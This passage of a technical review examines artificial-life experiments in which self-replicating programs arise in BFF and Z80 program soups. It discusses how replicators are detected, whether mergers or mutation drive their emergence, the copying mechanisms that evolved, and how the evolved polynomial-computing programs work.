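Agüera y Arcas concluded that replicators arise mainly when smaller ones merge, and that random mutation matters much less. He called this symbiogenesis, the biological term for separate organisms combining into a new one. He noted that replicators appeared even when he switched mutation off, and that the initial soup had far too few random bytes to contain a whole working program by chance.

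He then tested the idea by blocking mergers. Stellar Moments' *What If Intelligence Was There From the Start?* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave in 2025, describes how he traced each new replicator's ancestry and cancelled the interaction if the tree of mergers behind it was more than about 24 levels deep. He cancelled only about one interaction in a thousand, but no replicator took over the soup. The summary calls this a "clean causal proof" that complex programs need a deep ancestry of mergers.

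Machine Learning Street Talk's *Evolution "Doesn't Need" Mutation* (2026), which introduces a recording of the talk, is more cautious about generalizing the findings. It mentions that no replicators arose in SUBLEQ, another simple language, although they are possible there.

The blocking experiment could also have missed short-lived replicators. The researchers detected replicators only when they took over the soup, because a soup full of copies compresses to a much smaller size. A replicator that appeared and was soon overwritten would hardly have changed that size.

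### A direct test for replication

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, separated the two events by testing individual programs. The team included Agüera y Arcas and Versari, who had both worked on the 2024 experiments. Their detector works like this:

1. Put the program in the first half of a 128-byte tape and random bytes in the second half.
2. Run the tape.
3. Move the contents of the second half to the first half, and put new random bytes in the second.
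4. Continue until the tape has run five times.
5. Do all this nine times, with different random bytes each time.

A program that can't copy itself disappears after the first run, because step 3 replaces it with the contents of the second half. A replicator has to produce offspring that can also reproduce, regardless of which bytes they encounter.

The detector then compares the nine final tapes. In the first halves, it counts the positions where at least three tapes match the original program. In the second halves, it counts the positions where at least three tapes match one another. The lower count is the program's score, from 0 to 64, and a program that scores at least 48 counts as a replicator. Requiring a perfect score would exclude replicators that leave a few unimportant bytes of their partner in place. Knierim and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, but report that any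 threshold from about 20 upwards gives similar results. Random bytes score almost nothing, since nine of them have about a 0.13% chance of including three alike.

The two halves need different comparisons because some replicators reverse themselves with every copy. After five runs of such a replicator, the first half contains a fourth-generation copy in the original order, and the second half contains a fifth-generation copy in reverse.

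The researchers describe one program that the detector wrongly accepts. It consists almost entirely of the bytes 128 and 130 in alternation, with a four-byte copying loop near the start. Each copy lands two positions further along the tape. The alternating bytes look the same after a shift of two, so only the loop is out of place. By the fourth generation, the loop has moved eight positions, which creates four mismatches where it used to be and four where it is now. The score is therefore 64 − 8 = 56, well above the threshold. After about 30 generations, the loop runs off the end of the tape, wraps round to the front and breaks, but the detector checks only the first five.

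### How hard a replicator is to find

Knierim and colleagues used this detector to test whether interactions are a good way to find a first replicator. They ran the soup 100 times and checked both programs after every interaction. Then they checked random-byte programs that had never interacted.

| Source of programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5,000,000 |
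| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, as common as in the soup's own writing just before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes the two heads more likely to start 64 bytes apart, at matching positions in the two programs. A simple loop then copies each byte to the same position in the other program.

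The last method needed about 53 times fewer programs than the soup. Knierim and colleagues give a factor of roughly 25, but they seem to have compared programs with interactions, and each interaction counts as two programs.

These figures support part of the earlier argument. If one in 29 million random programs is a replicator, only about one in 3,600 soups of 8,000 tapes would contain one at the start. But replicators are common enough for a computer to find them by chance, without any mergers.

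A new random program changes every byte at once, whereas an interaction changes only 1–2% of them before a takeover. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also started with random programs and changed a small share of their bytes at each step. The table gives the number of programs tested per replicator, in millions:

| Share of bytes changed per step | All values equally likely | The soup's byte frequencies | Half instructions | Half instructions, with 64 |
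|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 950 | 35 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 440 | 19 | 4.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.52 |

The soup's figure is 5 million, so the result depends heavily on which bytes the mutations introduce. If all byte values are equally likely, mutation at the soup's own rate of change is 40 to 88 times slower than interaction. Mutation is faster only when someone who knows which bytes are instructions makes those bytes more common.

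Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is "not an unusually powerful search operator", and their figures support this. Much of the soup's advantage over uniform random bytes seems to come from filling the tapes with instructions, and a coin flip for each byte does that even better. However, they don't report a soup that starts with the same rich mixture of instructions, which would show whether interactions add anything once instructions are common.

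### Blocking mergers again

Knierim and colleagues also repeated the blocking experiment with their detector. They defined a merger as the copying of two or more neighbouring bytes that had not been copied together before. A merger's depth is the number of levels of earlier mergers behind it, and its width is the number of different strings that contributed to it. Whenever an interaction produced a merger over the limit, they cancelled the interaction and returned both tapes unchanged.

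Replicators still appeared, and even a limit of 2 delayed them only somewhat. The strictest limit forbade all copying, so programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1. Even then, replicators had appeared in 40% of runs after 50 million epochs, or rounds of interaction.

The replicators appeared but did not take over. This is unavoidable when all copying is forbidden, because the system cancels a replicator's first copy. Agüera y Arcas's blocking experiment therefore showed that deep mergers matter for takeover, but not that they matter for the appearance of a first replicator. The new results also do not settle whether mergers explain why programs become more elaborate after a takeover, as he also argued. Knierim and colleagues still think recombination is important in biology, but no longer consider these interactions a good model of it.

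### Two ways to copy 32 bytes

A detector shows that a program replicates, but not how. Cicala and colleagues studied Z80 programs, which sometimes evolved to halt only while under test. They inspected programs and execution traces by hand to find out which instructions did the copying, and found two main mechanisms.

The first to spread was a chain of load and push instructions. A load puts two bytes into a register, and a push writes them to the stack, an area of memory that the processor fills backwards, in this system from the end of the partner's half. The simplest version of the chain repeats the hexadecimal bytes 01 C5 sixteen times. The processor reads 01 as "load the next two bytes", which are C5 01, and reads the following C5 as "push them". Four bytes of code therefore write one copy of the chain's two repeating bytes into the partner.

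One pass through the chain makes eight pushes and writes only half of the copy. If the partner's half was empty, the processor continues into it, executes the new code there and wraps round to the beginning, until the copy is complete. The program has no loop of its own, so it needs the whole tape for the chain and has no room to calculate anything.

The second mechanism uses LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory. The program only has to set the source, the destination and the number of bytes. The number of polynomials that the population could calculate fell when load–push replicators spread, and recovered after LDIR replicators began to replace them.

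To follow this change, the researchers counted tapes that contained characteristic byte sequences, such as ED B0 for LDIR. They acknowledge that this method misses replicators with an idle instruction within the sequence. The method can also count bytes that the processor reads as something else, as in the program for n² whose copy instruction is inside a longer one. But the counts for all known types added up to nearly the whole population, so a common third type is unlikely.

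### Removing the instruction from the language

LDIR replicators also took over when the researchers switched off the polynomial tests, but more slowly, even though every program then interacted at the highest rate. The tests evidently favoured LDIR because it leaves space for other code.

To test whether this effect depended on LDIR, Cicala and colleagues made LDIR and two related instructions do nothing, which is like a knockout in the language instead of in one organism. A replacement evolved that used a loop around LDD, an instruction that copies a single byte. It spread much more slowly than LDIR had, and without the polynomial tests it failed to displace the load–push chain completely within ten million epochs. So the tests favoured compact copying in general, whether by LDIR or by an LDD loop.

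The researchers suspected that LDIR also won because it survives mutation better. They took a standard version of each replicator, changed one random byte, ran the program next to an empty partner, and repeated this for one, four or eight rounds. A replicator passed if its last copy was identical to itself. In 100 trials at each setting, LDIR always did best, followed by LDD and then load–push.

The size of the copying code explains much of this order. The standard LDIR replicator needs only four of its 32 bytes to copy itself, so a random mutation misses all four 88% of the time, and eight mutations in a row miss them 34% of the time. The LDD version needs eleven bytes, which lowers those figures to 66% and 3%. Every byte of the load–push chain takes part in copying, so every mutation hits copying code. LDIR's advantage may be smaller in the soup, because evolved LDIR replicators often use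 more than four bytes.

### A program in nine bytes

One of the shortest evolved programs that Cicala and colleagues annotate calculates n + 1. At the start, register D contains n and register HL contains 0. The program has to leave its answer in register E.

| Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | RET PO | nothing, because the condition for this return is false |
| 5E | LD E, (HL) | loads the byte at address 0, which is E0, into E |
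| 0E 09 | LD C, 9 | sets the number of bytes to copy to 9 |
| ED B0 | LDIR | copies nine bytes to the partner |
| 14 | INC D | raises D from n to n + 1 |
| 5A | LD E, D | puts the answer in E |
| 76 | HALT | stops |

The first byte, E0, does nothing as an instruction, but the second instruction uses it as a number. LDIR takes its destination from registers D and E together. E0 is 224 in decimal, which means address 32 because the memory has only 64 addresses and wraps round. The partner's half begins there. Replacing the first byte with the Z80's null instruction, whose value is 0, would change the destination to address 0, and the program would copy itself onto itself. This knockout would correctly show that the byte matters, but could wrongly suggest that it matters as a return instruction.

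The program copies only the nine bytes it needs and leaves the other 23 bytes of its partner unchanged. A higher number in the third instruction could make the answer wrong. LDIR raises the destination by 1 for every byte it copies, so after 32 bytes E would pass 255 and carry 1 into D, and the program would return n + 2. This explains why the program can't copy its whole tape, but it doesn't show that selection favored the number 9 for that reason.

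Whether the program counts as a replicator depends on the definition. It passes on all its working code but only 28% of its tape, so a detector that requires three quarters of the bytes to match, like Knierim and colleagues', would reject it.

### When the copy takes part in the calculation

Copying and arithmetic are separate steps in this program, but not in some longer ones. The program for n³ jumps into the partner's half during its calculation and runs the instructions it has just copied there. The partner's half contains only zeros when a check begins, so those instructions wouldn't be there without the copying step. Knocking out LDIR would therefore probably prevent both reproduction and the correct answer, and a knockout table would make LDIR look like part of the arithmetic.

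An even more entangled program evolved in an extended experiment with harder polynomials. It calculates n⁶ + n² + n by running one multiplication loop five times, sometimes adding 1 between passes. After each pass, it continues at an address it reads from its own copied code. When Cicala and colleagues changed one number in the program from 45 to 141, it made 13 passes and calculated a polynomial of degree 14. The intermediate values matched the same nested multiplication, which is good evidence that they had understood how the program works. However, they couldn't derive the pattern of added ones from the arithmetic alone and had to run the program to find it.

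### What an ancestor label follows

The population lived in 32 niches, each with its own polynomial, and 5% of pairings drew the partner from anywhere in the population. Programs in some niches solved their polynomial much earlier than those in others. Cicala and colleagues labeled every program with a niche to find out whether easy solutions led to harder ones.

Each program starts with the label of its niche. If a program that has passed its check interacts with a neighbour, both resulting programs take its label. If it interacts with a program from another niche, and its own niche has already solved its polynomial, the program in the partner's place takes the name of that niche. When a niche first solved its polynomial, the researchers recorded the labels of all its programs. They combined 2,000 runs into a table showing which niches tended to come before which others.

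Cicala and colleagues warn that a label does not show where the code for a solution came from. Suppose a program that calculates 2n enters the niche for n² + n, and mutations then replace all its arithmetic. Its descendants keep the label "2n" when they solve the new polynomial, although they may have inherited only the ability to copy themselves. The useful code could also be older than the label, if the lineage acquired it before passing through the niche for 2n. They call these cases "spurious ancestors", and say the table shows which niches supplied replicating material.

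In principle, the labels are even looser than that, because a partner receives the new label even if the first program failed to copy itself. Tags on individual bytes, like those in the 2024 experiments, would show which parts of a solution came from which niche, though not which mutation made them useful.

The researchers did test whether the table contained useful information. They trained whole populations on the polynomials along a common path through it, in order, starting with 2n, n² + n and 2n² + n. These populations did markedly better on quadratic and cubic polynomials than populations trained on a simple sequence starting with n, n² and n³. This suggests that the path includes good stepping stones. But the simple sequence required populations to solve n³, one of the hardest polynomials, at the third step, and the other sequence left it out, which could account for some of the difference.
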